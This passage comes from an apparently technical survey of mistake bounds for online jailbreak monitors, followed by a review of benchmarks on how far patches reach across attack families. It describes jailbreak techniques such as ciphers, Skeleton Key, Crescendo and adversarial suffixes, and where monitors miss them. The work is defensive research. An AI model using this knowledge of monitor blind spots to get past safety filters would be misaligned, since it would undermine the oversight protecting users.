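The lower bound assumes that harmless requests can be disguised as well as harmful ones. If the harmless request always arrived in its original wording, the monitor could block every other prompt and never be wrong. The assumption is reasonable because real users phrase harmless requests in many ways, but it means that some of the unavoidable "successful attacks" may be false alarms, where the monitor blocks a harmless request.

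For other classes, the gap between the two bounds can be very large. The general lower bound depends on how many thresholds a class contains, and a class of Littlestone dimension 65,536 is only certain to contain 16 of them. For such a class, Theorem 9 guarantees the attacker just two successes, while Theorem 8 allows up to 65,536. In Littlestone's game the adversary could force all 65,536, because it can send any prompt. Montasser and colleagues leave open how much the attacker's need to start from random requests protects the learner.

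### Forms and variants

A bound that counts single prompts is more informative about families when the rules link the labels within each family. Suppose attackers use K forms of disguise, and each form is either wholly dangerous or wholly harmless. A rule then assigns one label to each form, so there are 2^K rules and, by the halving argument, the dimension is at most K. It is at least K because an adversary can send one prompt from each form, and every combination of labels fits some rule.

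In this class, a monitor that tracks the surviving rules makes at most one mistake per form, because one correction determines the label of every other prompt in that form. If each form is a family, the number of mistakes equals the number of families in which the monitor makes a mistake.

Suppose each form has V variants, and knowing one variant's label doesn't help predict the others. There are K × V labels to learn, and every combination fits some rule, so the dimension is K × V. The adversary can force V mistakes in every form, but the mistakes come from only K families.

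Many classes lie between these two. In the table, the forms are the four techniques from the invented log (cipher, rare language, role play and story), and each has 63 variants. The forms are independent, so the total is four times the number for one form.

| Labels within one form | Dimension per form | Dimension for four forms | Families with a mistake, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 63 variants share one label | 1 | 4 | 4 |
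| At most one variant is harmful | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Variants are harmful up to an unknown cutoff | 6 | 24 | 4 |
| Harmful variants form one unbroken band | 10 | 40 | 4 |
| Every variant has its own independent label | 63 | 252 | 4 |

The cutoff has 64 possible positions, which gives log₂(64) = 6. The figure for a band comes from a formula for rules of this shape, which Daga and Ramu (2026) proved in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*

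The first two rows have the same dimension for different reasons. If all variants share a label, one correction determines the labels of the other 62. If at most one variant is harmful, the monitor can allow every prompt until it makes its one mistake, and the correction then protects only against a repeat of that prompt. So a low dimension isn't evidence that a patch for one prompt works on the rest of its family.

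Merging ciphers and rare languages into one disguise family changes the last column from 4 to 3 but leaves the dimensions the same, because they depend on what the monitor has to learn separately, however the attacks are named. They also rest on the assumption that each correction reveals the label of one prompt, so feedback that covers a whole group needs its own analysis.

### Why the bounds are hard to use

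Theorem 8 requires a hypothesis class with finite dimension, and some very simple classes don't have one. Suppose each prompt has a danger score between 0 and 1, and the right rule blocks every score above an unknown cutoff. The adversary can always send a score between the highest known benign score and the lowest known harmful one, declare the monitor wrong, and repeat this forever. The dimension is therefore infinite, although the class is easy to learn from random examples. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) points out that the class in which exactly one real number is harmful has dimension 1, even though it also contains infinitely many rules.

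Computers store numbers with limited precision, which makes these dimensions finite. A 32-bit score has at most 2³² different values, so the monitor can find the cutoff with about 32 mistakes. For a neural network, the same argument gives a bound too large to be useful. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters can express at most 2^(16 billion) rules, so the halving bound is 16 billion mistakes. The true dimension may be far lower, but nobody has a practical way to calculate it.

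Daga and Ramu say that researchers know exact values for only a handful of natural classes, and that nobody had published one before, even for a class as simple as a single band. The obvious learner for a band waits for the first harmful example and then searches for each end separately. They found that an adversary can force this learner to make one more mistake than necessary for about half of the list lengths below 100,000.

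The Standard Optimal Algorithm would have to calculate two such dimensions for every prompt. Littlestone defined it without considering computing time. *Improved Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension via (Unbalanced) Biclique* (Manurangsi, 2022) cites a proof that calculating the dimension is PSPACE-complete when the class has a compact description, as does the class of rules a network can express. Computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm exists for PSPACE-complete problems. *Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension* (Manurangsi and Rubinstein, 2017) showed that, under a standard assumption about computing time, no fast algorithm can even approximate the dimension arbitrarily well, including when the input lists every rule in full.

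A low mistake bound can come with an impractical running time. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) describes a class that an algorithm can learn with at most one mistake, but the algorithm's running time per round grows exponentially.

Realizability may also fail. Two reviewers may label the same prompt differently, the company may change its policy, or the right rule may be too complicated for the class. Montasser and colleagues prove their attack bounds only for the realizable case. Daniely, Mehalel and Mossel (2025), in *Online Learning of Neural Networks*, use a general method for turning a mistake bound M into a guarantee for sequences with some wrong labels. Over T prompts, a learner that randomizes its predictions makes about √(M × T) more mistakes on average than the best rule, ignoring logarithmic factors. With M = 25, that is about 5,000 extra mistakes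 over a million prompts and about 10,000 over four million. The number of extra mistakes no longer has a fixed limit, but their share of all prompts shrinks as T grows.

### Bounds a developer can compute

Some practical learners have mistake bounds that are easy to calculate. One is Winnow, the main algorithm in Littlestone's paper. It applies to the earlier class of rules, which name some of n features and block any prompt that has at least one of the named features. The simple learner could raise up to n false alarms on this class. If the right rule names only k features, Winnow makes at most 2k × log₂(n) + 2 mistakes. With a million features, of which three matter, that is at most 121 mistakes.

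Winnow starts each feature with a weight of 1. It blocks a prompt if the weights of the prompt's features add up to more than n/2. It doubles those weights after a missed attack and sets them to zero after a false alarm. The weights of the features that matter grow quickly, because every missed attack has at least one of these features and no false alarm has any.

The perceptron takes a prompt's embedding x, a list of numbers that represents the prompt's meaning. It keeps a list of weights w, which all start at zero, and multiplies each weight by the matching entry of x. If the sum of these products, written w·x, is positive, it labels the prompt harmful. After each mistake, it adds y times x to w, where y is +1 for a harmful prompt and −1 for a benign one.

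The perceptron's mistake bound depends on R, the greatest length of any embedding, and the margin γ, which measures how clearly a flat boundary through the origin separates harmful from benign prompts. Formally, some vector u of length 1 must satisfy y(u·x) ≥ γ > 0 for every prompt in the sequence. The perceptron then makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes, a result that *Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (2013) credits to Albert Novikoff (1962).

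The proof compares two ways of measuring the weights after M mistakes. Each mistake adds y(u·x) to u·w, and this is at least γ, so

u·w ≥ Mγ.

Each mistake also changes the squared length of w by 2y(w·x) + |x|². The first term is zero or negative, because the perceptron had the wrong label, and the second is at most R². Hence

|w|² ≤ MR², or |w| ≤ R√M.

Since u has length 1, u·w can't be greater than |w|. Therefore Mγ ≤ R√M, and dividing by γ√M and squaring gives M ≤ (R/γ)².

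If the developer scales every embedding to length 1 and the margin is 0.05, the limit is (1/0.05)² = 400 mistakes. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that such a bound doesn't depend on the dimension of the data, which here is the number of entries in each embedding. If the boundary need not pass through the origin, the version in *Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (2020) replaces R² with R² + 1, which raises the limit to 800.

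Each of the 400 mistakes is a single misclassified prompt, including false alarms, and all of them could come from one family. The bound also requires the embeddings to stay fixed while the perceptron learns. A developer can keep them fixed by training only a linear layer on top of a frozen language model, but fine-tuning the whole model changes the embeddings, so the proof no longer applies.

Daniely and colleagues extend the idea to networks with several layers, whose neurons output only a sign. Without a margin, an adversary can force unlimited mistakes even on a network with one input and one output. If every neuron in every layer has margin γ, the bound grows roughly as 1/γ^(4L+2), where L is the number of layers. For two layers and a margin of 0.05, that is about 10 trillion, before constants and logarithmic factors. They don't know whether the bound has to grow this fast with depth.

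The main difficulty with the perceptron bound is that the margin γ has to hold for future prompts too. A developer who measures a margin of 0.05 on last year's log knows that a perceptron would have made at most 400 mistakes on that log. But attackers have good reason to look for prompts near the boundary. If one finds a disguise next year that reduces the margin to 0.01, the limit rises to 10,000. If a disguise mixes harmful prompts with benign ones so that no flat boundary separates them, the theorem gives no limit.

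## Bounds when one mistake teaches about a whole group

A developer who finds a successful jailbreak can often learn more than the label of one prompt. If the attacker hid a request in a cipher, decoding the prompt reveals the plain request, and the monitor could then block that request in every other disguise. *Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) studies a learner that gets this kind of feedback and works out exactly how many mistakes an adversary can force it to make.

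### One round of the game

From the start, the monitor knows the perturbation set U(x) of every request x. A round has four steps:

1. The adversary sends a disguised prompt z.
2. The monitor labels z harmful or benign.
3. The adversary reveals the request x behind the prompt and its true label y. It may choose any request that has z among its forms.
4. The monitor discards every rule that gives any form in U(x) a label other than y.

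This game differs from Littlestone's in the discarding step. Suppose a harmful request has a cipher form and a role-play form, and the monitor misses the cipher form. In Littlestone's game, a rule that blocks the cipher form but allows the role-play form would survive, because it labelled the prompt correctly. In this game, the monitor discards that rule, even though nobody has sent the role-play form yet.

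The adversary is also stronger than the attacker that Montasser and colleagues studied, because it chooses the requests as well as the disguises, whereas that attacker had to start from random requests. Its only restriction is realizability, which now means that some rule in the class correctly labels every form of every request the adversary reveals.

### Trees with two requests at each node

Each node in Littlestone's mistake tree holds one prompt, while each node in Ashkezari's holds two requests, x₀ and x₁, that share at least one form. The "benign" branch means that the real request was x₀ and was benign, and the "harmful" branch means that it was x₁ and was harmful. A rule fits a path if it correctly labels every form of every request chosen on that path, and every path must have at least one rule in the class that fits it. The adversarial Littlestone dimension, L, is the depth of the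 deepest such tree.

The pairs represent the adversary's opportunities to deceive the monitor. A prompt that asks for a scene in a poisoner's laboratory might hide a request for a recipe, or it might come from a novelist who wants only the scene. The adversary sends a prompt that fits both requests, waits for the monitor to label it, and then reveals whichever request makes the label wrong.

By Ashkezari's Theorem 10, L is the best mistake bound a monitor can guarantee when the adversary can predict its labels. The adversary can force L mistakes by following the tree from top to bottom. To show that a monitor can make at most L mistakes, Ashkezari starts with an easier game, in which the monitor sees both candidate requests and only has to pick the real one. The Standard Optimal Algorithm works in this game with little change, so the monitor picks the wrong request at most L times.

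In the full game, the monitor receives only z, which may have many possible sources. It compares every possible benign source with every possible harmful one, using the learner from the easier game to pick the winner. If one source wins all its comparisons, the monitor predicts that source's label. When the prediction is wrong, the real request must have lost at least one comparison, since otherwise the monitor would have predicted its label. The learner picked the wrong side in that comparison, which it can do at most L times. Ashkezari proves the same result for more than two labels, which would cover a monitor that also identifies the type of harm.

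### From 252 mistakes to four

Suppose the prompts fall into K groups of m prompts each, and attackers can turn a prompt into any other in its group but not into one outside it. Suppose also that the class contains every possible labelling of the prompts. Its ordinary Littlestone dimension is then K × m, as in the earlier example of independent variants.

The adversarial dimension is only K. Two requests share a form only if they are in the same group, so each node of the tree belongs to one group. Once a path passes through a group, that group's label is fixed. A second node from the same group would need a branch with the opposite label, and no rule fits both. A path can therefore visit each group at most once, so the dimension is at most K. It is also at least K, because a tree that visits all the groups in turn has depth K.

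With four groups of 63 prompts, the bound falls from 252 mistakes to 4 because we now assume the adversary uses only labellings that give every prompt in a group the same label. The class still contains all 2²⁵² rules.

A monitor can reach this bound by storing one label per group. *Online nearest neighbor classification* (Dasgupta and So, 2023) uses the same learner to illustrate the case where the clusters are known, and the learner makes at most one mistake in each cluster.

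### Never more mistakes, but sometimes no fewer

The adversarial dimension can't exceed the ordinary one. We can turn any tree of paired requests into an ordinary mistake tree of the same depth by replacing each pair with a single form z that both requests share. The rule that fits a path in the original tree labels all forms of the chosen requests correctly, including z, so it also fits the corresponding path in the new tree. If no request has any disguise, each pair is one request written twice, and the two dimensions are equal.

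When perturbation sets overlap, group feedback may not help at all. One example is the earlier class of danger scores with an unknown cutoff, a class with infinite ordinary dimension. If a disguise can move a request's score by up to 0.1 in either direction and the adversary sends a prompt with score 0.5, the request behind it could be a benign one at 0.4 or a harmful one at 0.6.

If the monitor blocks the prompt, the adversary reveals the benign request, so every score from 0.3 to 0.5 is benign. If the monitor allows it, the adversary reveals the harmful request, so every score from 0.5 to 0.7 is harmful. Either correction labels a wide range of scores, but it narrows down the cutoff no more than the label of 0.5 alone would have. The adversary can keep halving the range where the cutoff might be, so the adversarial dimension is infinite too.

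### The price of the better bound

The bound requires the right rule to give every form of a request the same label. This condition fails if a burglar and a locksmith can ask about a lock in exactly the same words and the true label depends on who is asking. No rule can label the shared prompt correctly for both, so Theorem 10 doesn't cover a sequence that includes both requests.

The developer must also find out which request was behind the prompt. This is easy when a reviewer can decode a cipher and harder when the prompt is a vague story. If the groups don't overlap, the monitor doesn't need this information, because the prompt shows which group it belongs to. Ashkezari leaves open whether a learner can do without it when the groups overlap.

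*Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang, 2024) analyzes a related game in which the learner sees only the input a user submits, which may differ from the original. Users know the current classifier and change their input to a form it accepts if they can, and otherwise leave it alone. For a jailbreak monitor, accepting a prompt means letting it through. If the monitor wrongly blocks a harmless request, the user had no form that would have passed and so submitted the original. The monitor may receive only a disguised version of an attack it misses.

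The monitor can therefore learn much less from a missed attack in this game. Suppose the prompt could have come from any of three requests, each either harmful or benign, which gives eight possible combinations. If the monitor learns which request it was, it can rule out the four combinations in which that request is benign. Otherwise, it can rule out only the combination in which all three are benign.

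Ahmadi and colleagues find the exact mistake bound for deterministic learners in this game too. Their tree has a separate branch for every form in which an attack could get through, and one for a wrongly blocked request. If every input can take every form, the bound is only 1, even with infinitely many inputs, because a rule that accepts any form then accepts every user.

### Requests against techniques

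Ashkezari's theorem doesn't describe a typical jailbreak patch. In a table with one row per request and one column per technique, the theorem groups each row, which contains all the disguises of one request. A patch usually targets a column, since proliferation applies one observed technique to other requests.

Suppose there are four requests and three techniques, all twelve combinations are attacks, and the monitor starts by letting everything through. The number of attacks it misses depends on what it blocks after each miss.

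| Blocked after each miss | Misses in the worst case |
| --- | --- |
| Only that combination of request and technique | 12 |
| That request in every technique (the row) | 4 |
| Every request in that technique (the column) | 3 |
| Both the row and the column | 3 |

In the last case, each miss uses up a row and a column, and the columns run out first. The adversary can send one request in a cipher, another as role play and a third as a story. After these three misses, the monitor blocks all three techniques, so it also stops the fourth request, even though it has never seen that request.

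With a thousand requests and three techniques, blocking rows allows up to 1,000 misses, while blocking columns still allows only 3. Blocking rows would be better if attackers had few requests and kept inventing techniques.

Learning by rows also reveals that the plain request is harmful, which the developer usually knows already. In Ashkezari's game, the monitor can list every request that might be behind a disguised prompt and only has to learn which ones are harmful. A real monitor is more likely to fail because it doesn't recognize the disguised request.

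One could apply the theorem to columns by treating each technique as the "request" and everything written with it as the perturbation set. The proof still works, and the dimension for three techniques is 3. But the correct rule would then have to give everything in a column the same label.

### Harmless requests in the same column

Columns rarely have one label, because people also use role play and stories for harmless purposes. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang and colleagues applied jailbreak tactics to harmless requests to make 78,706 benign prompts that look like jailbreaks. Because these prompts are synthetic, they show that the forms can carry harmless content, but not how often real users write that way. *Reflect-Guard* (2026) describes a monitor that reasons about each prompt before judging it. Its false alarms in tests included a prompt about a story set at a hacking competition.

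If a monitor blocks all role play, it makes a mistake every time a harmless role-play prompt arrives, so it can make unlimited mistakes. Lifting the block after a false alarm doesn't help, because the adversary can then send a role-play attack, wait for the monitor to restore the block, and send another harmless prompt.

A monitor that learns the request behind each prompt can generalize across both requests and techniques. It blocks a new request if the technique has caused a miss before, and allows it otherwise. Once it has learned a request's true label, it uses that label whatever the technique. Suppose there are R harmful requests, B benign ones and C techniques. Each miss involves a new harmful request and a technique that hasn't caused a miss before, so the number of misses is at most the smaller of R and C. Each false alarm involves a new benign request, so there are at most B false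 alarms.

The alternative, a row-only monitor, ignores columns and lets every new request through. It makes at most R misses and no false alarms. With 1,000 harmful requests, 5,000 benign ones and three techniques, it could miss 1,000 attacks, while the combined monitor would miss at most 3 but could raise 5,000 false alarms. The row-only monitor has the better mistake bound, but a developer guarding against chemical weapons might still choose the combined monitor because it could miss far fewer attacks.

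A monitor could avoid much of this conflict if it judged the request separately from its form. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) describes a classifier that uses the internal activations of the language model Llama 3.1-8B. It sorts prompts into four classes by whether they are direct or disguised and whether their intent is benign or harmful, and it classified 94% of test prompts correctly. On harmfulness alone, it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random benign one about 98% of the time. But the training and test prompts came from the same dataset, so the classifier may do worse on unfamiliar techniques.

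### Tables with a few kinds of row

A learner can learn about other entries from one mistake even when the entries in a row have different labels. *Learning Binary Relations and Total Orders* (Goldman, Rivest and Schapire, 1993) studies tables whose rows fall into k types, where rows of the same type agree in every column. Such a table could describe a developer's policy that depends on form, for example one that allows some biology questions in plain words but requires the monitor to block them in a cipher.

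For a table of n rows and m columns, they show that the halving algorithm makes at most

k × m + (n − k) × log₂(k)

mistakes. The first term is the cost of learning one full row of each type, and the second is the cost of finding out which type each remaining row belongs to. With 1,000 requests, 20 techniques and four types of request, the limit is 80 + 996 × 2 = 2,072, although the table has 20,000 cells. Goldman and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee fewer when k is a power of two and an adversary chooses the order of the cells.

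The columns can fall into types as well, which brings the model closer to attack families. Herbster, Pasteris and Tse (2019), in *Online Matrix Completion with Side Information*, consider k types of row and ℓ types of column, so the table has k × ℓ blocks with one label each. If the learner has good information about which rows and columns are alike, the number of mistakes it makes grows roughly in proportion to k × ℓ, ignoring logarithmic factors. A monitor might get this information from embeddings of the requests and a taxonomy of the techniques. With five types of request and two families of technique, there are only ten blocks to learn.

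The ignored factors are large at this scale. Without any information about similarity, the paper's formula gives about 51,000 mistakes for the table of 1,000 requests and 20 techniques, more than the table's 20,000 cells. Even the most favorable reading of the paper's result for perfect information gives about 350 mistakes, or 35 for each block.

### When the developer isn't sure which disguises work

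Ashkezari also considers a monitor that doesn't know the perturbation sets but has a finite list of possibilities. Suppose the developer knows of ten techniques but isn't sure which of them preserve a request's meaning. Each technique is either in U or not, so U has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible versions. The developer can't assume that all ten preserve meaning, because if one garbles a harmful request so badly that the result is harmless, no correct rule gives all ten forms the same label.

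The monitor runs one copy of the learner for each version and follows the majority. After each round, it drops the copies that were wrong, and when none are left, it starts again with all of them. The copy with the right version makes at most L mistakes, so the monitor runs out of copies at most L times. With N versions, each of these passes costs at most log₂(N) + 1 mistakes, because every mistake removes at least half of the remaining copies. The final pass, in which the right copy survives, costs at most log₂(N). The total is at most

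(L + 1) × log₂(N) + L.

For L = 4 and 1,024 versions, the bound is 54 mistakes. Ashkezari's Theorem 17 leaves out the final "+ L". This must be a slip, because the bound would be zero with only one version, but by Theorem 10 the adversary can force L mistakes.

Theorem 16 gives a different bound for a monitor that randomizes its predictions. If L* is the largest dimension among the versions, the expected number of mistakes is at most L* plus terms that grow with √(L* × log N) and log N. With L* = 4 and the same 1,024 versions, the bound is around 20 if the hidden constants are close to 1. But this bound is useless if any version has infinite dimension, even if that version isn't the right one, while the bound in Theorem 17 depends only on the dimension of the right version.

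Unlike these two theorems, the bound of Montasser and colleagues can cover an eleventh technique that the developer hasn't thought of, because it doesn't require a list of disguises.

### When no rule is perfect

If no rule labels every form of every request correctly, Ashkezari instead bounds the monitor's regret against the best rule. Over T prompts, a randomized monitor can keep its expected regret to at most about √(L × T × log T), and no monitor can guarantee less than about √(L × T), both up to a constant factor. With L = 4 and a million prompts, these expressions are about 7,400 and 2,000, leaving out the constant factors.

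Group feedback helps less here than in the realizable case. In the four-group example, it reduced the dimension from 252 to 4, a factor of 63. Regret grows with the square root of the dimension, so it falls only by a factor of about 8.

The comparison also favors the monitor. Ashkezari counts a mistake against the best rule whenever it would mislabel any form of the request, even if it correctly labels the form the attacker sent. The monitor's mistakes are counted only on the form it received. A monitor with a regret of 2,000 can therefore have made over 2,000 more mistakes than the best rule on the prompts that actually arrived.

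The method behind the upper bound isn't practical because it runs a separate copy of the learner for every set of up to L rounds in which the learner might need to update. For a million prompts and L = 4, that is up to about 10²⁴ copies.

A monitor that never sees the original requests can do much worse. In the game Ahmadi and colleagues study, the mistake bound includes a term equal to the best rule's number of mistakes times the largest number of other forms any input can take. If the best rule makes 100 mistakes and a request can take 50 other forms, this term alone is on the order of 5,000. They cite an earlier proof that, on some problems, no deterministic learner can avoid making mistakes on this scale.

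### One stored example for a whole region

A monitor using the nearest neighbour rule can also learn about many prompts from one mistake, without access to the perturbation sets or the plain requests. It stores the embedding and true label of every prompt it has received, and gives each new prompt the label of the closest stored one.

Dasgupta and So (2024), in *Online Consistency of the Nearest Neighbor Rule*, prove that this monitor makes at most one mistake in certain regions, whatever order the prompts arrive in. All prompts in such a region have the same label, and any two of them are closer to each other than either is to a prompt with the other label. Once the monitor has stored one prompt from the region, every later prompt there is closer to that prompt than to any stored prompt with the other label, so the monitor can get only the first one wrong.

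In the example with danger scores, suppose all benign prompts score between 0 and 0.3 and all harmful ones between 0.7 and 1. Two prompts on the same side are at most 0.3 apart, while prompts on opposite sides are at least 0.4 apart. So each side is one region, and the monitor makes at most two mistakes.

If attackers can write prompts that score inside the gap, the regions near the boundary shrink and their number grows. With no gap, the monitor can be wrong every time. Dasgupta and So give an example in which the prompts alternate between the two sides of the boundary, each a third as far from it as the last. The stored prompt closest to each new one is always the previous prompt, which has the opposite label.

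Regions don't necessarily match attack families. Embeddings may group prompts by topic, so the monitor could make separate mistakes on ciphered requests about fraud and ciphered requests about weapons. Role-play attacks may also lie close to harmless role play, which would make the regions around them small.

Dasgupta and So show that, under mild conditions, the share of prompts the rule gets wrong still eventually falls to zero against an adversary that can't aim at arbitrarily small regions. How fast it falls depends heavily on d, the number of entries in each embedding. In their 2023 analysis, the share of mistakes after T prompts is at most about T^(−1/(d+1)) for a reasonably smooth boundary, even if the prompts arrive at random. After a million prompts, that bound is 1% for embeddings with two entries and 98% for embeddings with 768.

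## How far one patch reaches within a family

A developer who fine-tunes a monitor on one jailbreak has to test how much of that jailbreak's group the patch covers, whereas a theorem can assume that one correction settles the labels of every prompt in the group. Peng and colleagues built a benchmark for such tests, RapidResponseBench, which measures how often attacks still succeed after the developer has seen a few examples of each technique.

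### Six techniques, one example of each

The benchmark covers six published techniques, each with an original form and an unseen variant.

| Technique | Type of attack | What the variant changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PAIR | A second language model rewrites the prompt until it works | Adds translated words, misspellings and stray characters |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or program to complete | Uses a paragraph to complete instead |
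| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to add warnings instead of refusing | Adds another instruction |
| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Approaches the request over several turns | Encodes the user's turns |
| Cipher | Encodes the request | Uses a different code |

Peng and colleagues ran these attacks against GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each behind the same monitor, Llama Guard 2. They used three sets of 100 harmful requests: one to produce the jailbreaks that the developer observes, one to test the original techniques and one to test the variants. The sets don't overlap, so a monitor can't pass the tests by memorizing requests. Another language model judged whether each attack produced a harmful answer.

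The study compared five ways of patching. Three produce a new filter by fine-tuning the monitor, training a simple classifier on embeddings, or having a language model write text patterns that match known jailbreaks. The fourth leaves the monitor's weights unchanged and shows it the five most similar known jailbreaks along with each new prompt. The fifth adds a reminder to the user's prompt to steer the target model away from harmful answers. All five use proliferated jailbreaks as well as observed ones.

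Fine-tuning worked best. After one observed example of each technique, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the original techniques and by 93.6% on the variants, averaged over the three models. Matching text patterns cut the success rate more than 15-fold on the original techniques but lost much more of its effect on the variants than fine-tuning did, as one would expect of a method that matches particular wording.

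The two percentages are relative to the success rate before the patch. If 40% of attacks succeeded at first, for example, 0.16% would still succeed in the original form and 2.6% as variants. Nearly all the remaining successes would come from variants.

Much of this reach comes from the generated examples. When Peng and colleagues trained the fine-tuned monitor only on copies of the observed jailbreaks, attacks succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over originals and variants. With 1,000 proliferation attempts per technique, the rate fell to about 1.3%. Both training sets were the same size, so the gain came from the variety of the examples. The text patterns and the embedding classifier improved by only about half. A more capable generator also helped the fine-tuned monitor, though not steadily. Going from the weakest generator to the strongest cut attack success by about 40%.

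In the online game's terms, the benchmark starts with six known misses, one per technique, and the remaining success rate indicates how many more to expect.

### What the averages hide

An average attack success rate of 1.3% over six techniques could mean 1.3% for each, or 7.8% for one and zero for the other five. In the second case, an attacker who tried all six would soon find the one that works and use only that, so the developer would face a success rate of 7.8%.

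Such differences are likely, because proliferation sometimes failed. One generated cipher prompt was supposed to be a question about how to break into a network, but it decodes to a muddled question about securing access to one. In another case, the generator was supposed to write a Skeleton Key prompt about making a bomb but wrote one about a household warning device.

Training on many examples like the warning device could also make the monitor block a technique whatever the request. The prompt has the form of an attack but makes a harmless request, and the training data labels it a jailbreak. On a test made up only of attacks, a patch that caused this overblocking would appear to reach very well across the family.

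Peng and colleagues checked for false alarms on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and found that fine-tuning raised the refusal rate only slightly. But the monitor had trained on benign prompts from the same collection, which they think partly explains the result. Ordinary chat prompts also rarely look like jailbreaks, so a monitor could easily pass this check and still block harmless requests that do.

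The attack success rate differs from the monitor's error rate because it leaves out false alarms and attacks that the monitor missed but the target model refused. For instance, many-shot attacks never succeeded against GPT-4o, so the researchers excluded that combination, but the monitor may still have missed some of those attacks. On a given set of attacks, the monitor's miss rate is therefore at least as high as the attack success rate, and possibly much higher.

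Peng and colleagues also leave open what happens when attackers know how the developer patches. Such attackers could, for example, design techniques to proliferate badly, and the benchmark contains no techniques designed that way.

### A weaker patch or a new family

Whether 93.6% is a good result depends on how the developer defined a family. If a family includes its variants, the patch covered the family less well than the 99.6% figure suggests. If each variant is its own family, the patch stopped most attacks from families the monitor had never seen.

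Suppose one prompt in the old cipher and twenty in the new code get through after the patch. The prompt count rises by 21 however the families are defined. If the cipher family is defined broadly enough to include the new code, all 21 misses belong to it. Otherwise, one belongs to it and the other twenty belong to a new family.

The variants also differ in how far they are from the originals. The many-shot variant is a longer version of the same attack, and few people would call it a new family. Text encoded with a new code may share almost nothing with text in the old code, although a person would describe the technique in the same words. A developer can't tell from an average over both kinds of change which kind the patch handles.

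Two of the variants borrow from other techniques in the benchmark. The Crescendo variant encodes the user's turns, and the monitor had trained on encoded prompts from the cipher attacks. The PAIR variant adds misspellings, translated words and stray characters, all of which ReNeLLM also uses. Because the monitor trained on all six techniques at once, examples of one technique may have helped it stop a variant of another. Measuring the reach of a single patch would require training on one technique at a time.

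### How many updates a new technique needs

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) updated a monitor on one jailbreak technique at a time. The monitor is built on GPT-2, a small language model with 137 million parameters. They tested ten techniques, including role play, several encodings and translation into Zulu. For each technique, they set aside 50 prompts for testing and gave the monitor the others, about fifty, one by one, updating it after every prompt. They reset the monitor before starting the next technique.

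Unpatched monitors can miss most such attacks. In a preliminary test, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard caught 72% of harmful requests when they were plainly worded but only 12% when they were written in Base64, a standard text encoding.

AdaptiveGuard reached its best detection rate on a new technique after a median of two updates, and the slowest technique took 38. Llama Guard, updated in the same way, needed a median of four and at most 44. Attacks that put the request in a fixed template were among the quickest to learn. Base64 and Zulu attacks took longer, and their detection rates often levelled off lower.

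These counts include updates on prompts that the monitor had labelled correctly, so they may be higher than the number of mistakes. Each update used one prompt, so a monitor that needs two updates can miss at most two prompts before its detection rate levels off. After that, the number of misses depends on how high the detection rate is.

On the attack technique it handled worst, AdaptiveGuard levelled off at catching 90% of prompts. This version was trained with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. When Yang and colleagues retrained all the weights instead, the monitor caught every test prompt for every technique. But it did worse on ordinary prompts, where its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, was 80% instead of 85%.

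Yang and colleagues also ran one monitor through all ten techniques without resetting it. When it trained on every available prompt, it ended with 100% detection on each technique. When they instead stopped updating for a technique once detection reached 95%, final detection was 86% for Base64 and 92% for Zulu. It is unclear why those figures are below 95%. They conclude that the two techniques need more updates, but later updates may also have undone part of the earlier patches.

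The families in this experiment are narrow because each keeps the same template or encoding and changes only the request. The results therefore show how far a patch reaches across requests, not across variants of the template or encoding. The updates also used only attacks, and the benign test prompts were all in plain language. A monitor that had learned to block everything in Base64 would get a perfect score on the Base64 test, and the experiment would not reveal its false alarms.

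### One construction, 850 requests

A test set can contain many prompts and still cover very little of a family. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a published set of attacks called SAA, which add a template and a machine-optimized string of characters to a request. The prompts all contain the same request and differ mainly in the added string. A monitor could catch them all by recognizing that request.

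Tehabsim and colleagues put 850 different requests into the same construction. They tested several monitors that read a language model's activations. One of these, MTK, compares each prompt with 1,600 stored examples, half benign and half malicious. They set MTK's threshold to flag about 5% of benign prompts from real users.

They also made a change that works like a patch, replacing 200 of the 800 malicious examples with SAA attacks that weren't in the test set and then resetting the threshold. They tested this change on the original SAA prompts, so the last two columns of the table measure how far it reaches across different strings added to one request.

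| Model whose activations MTK reads | Caught: 850 requests | Caught: same requests without the added string | Original set, before the patch | Original set, after the patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | 11.2% | 93.5% | 4.0% | 70.6% |
| Llama 3 | 0.7% | 96.9% | 0.2% | 100% |
| Mistral | 99.9% | 99.5% | 43.8% | 32.4% |
| Vicuna | 1.8% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 100% |

On Llama 3, the unpatched monitor missed 844 of the 850 prompts. That is 844 mistakes if we count prompts and one if we count techniques. The monitor caught nearly all of the requests once the researchers removed the added string, so the requests were not hard to recognize.

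With the patch, the monitor caught every attack in the test set on Llama 3 and Vicuna and most of them on Llama 2. On Mistral, the patch made detection worse. As a control, the researchers replaced the same number of stored examples with ordinary malicious prompts, and detection on Llama 3 stayed at 0.2%. So the SAA examples caused the improvement on Llama 3, but the Mistral result shows that adding examples of an attack doesn't always help the monitor catch it.

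Mistral's numbers also vary a great deal by chance. The figures before and after the patch are averages over three banks of stored examples, while the figure for 850 requests comes from a single bank. Detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100% depending only on which examples were in the bank. A developer who tests one version of a patch may therefore report a detection rate that is high or low by chance.

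The threshold matters just as much. On Llama 2, the share of original SAA prompts that MTK caught rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false alarm rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%. These prompts evidently get very similar scores, so a small change in the threshold can determine whether nearly all of them are stopped or get through. When false alarms were limited to 1%, MTK caught less than 1% of these prompts on every model, including Mistral, where a single bank had caught all of them at 5%. A miss rate for a family therefore means little without the false alarm rate at which the developer measured it.

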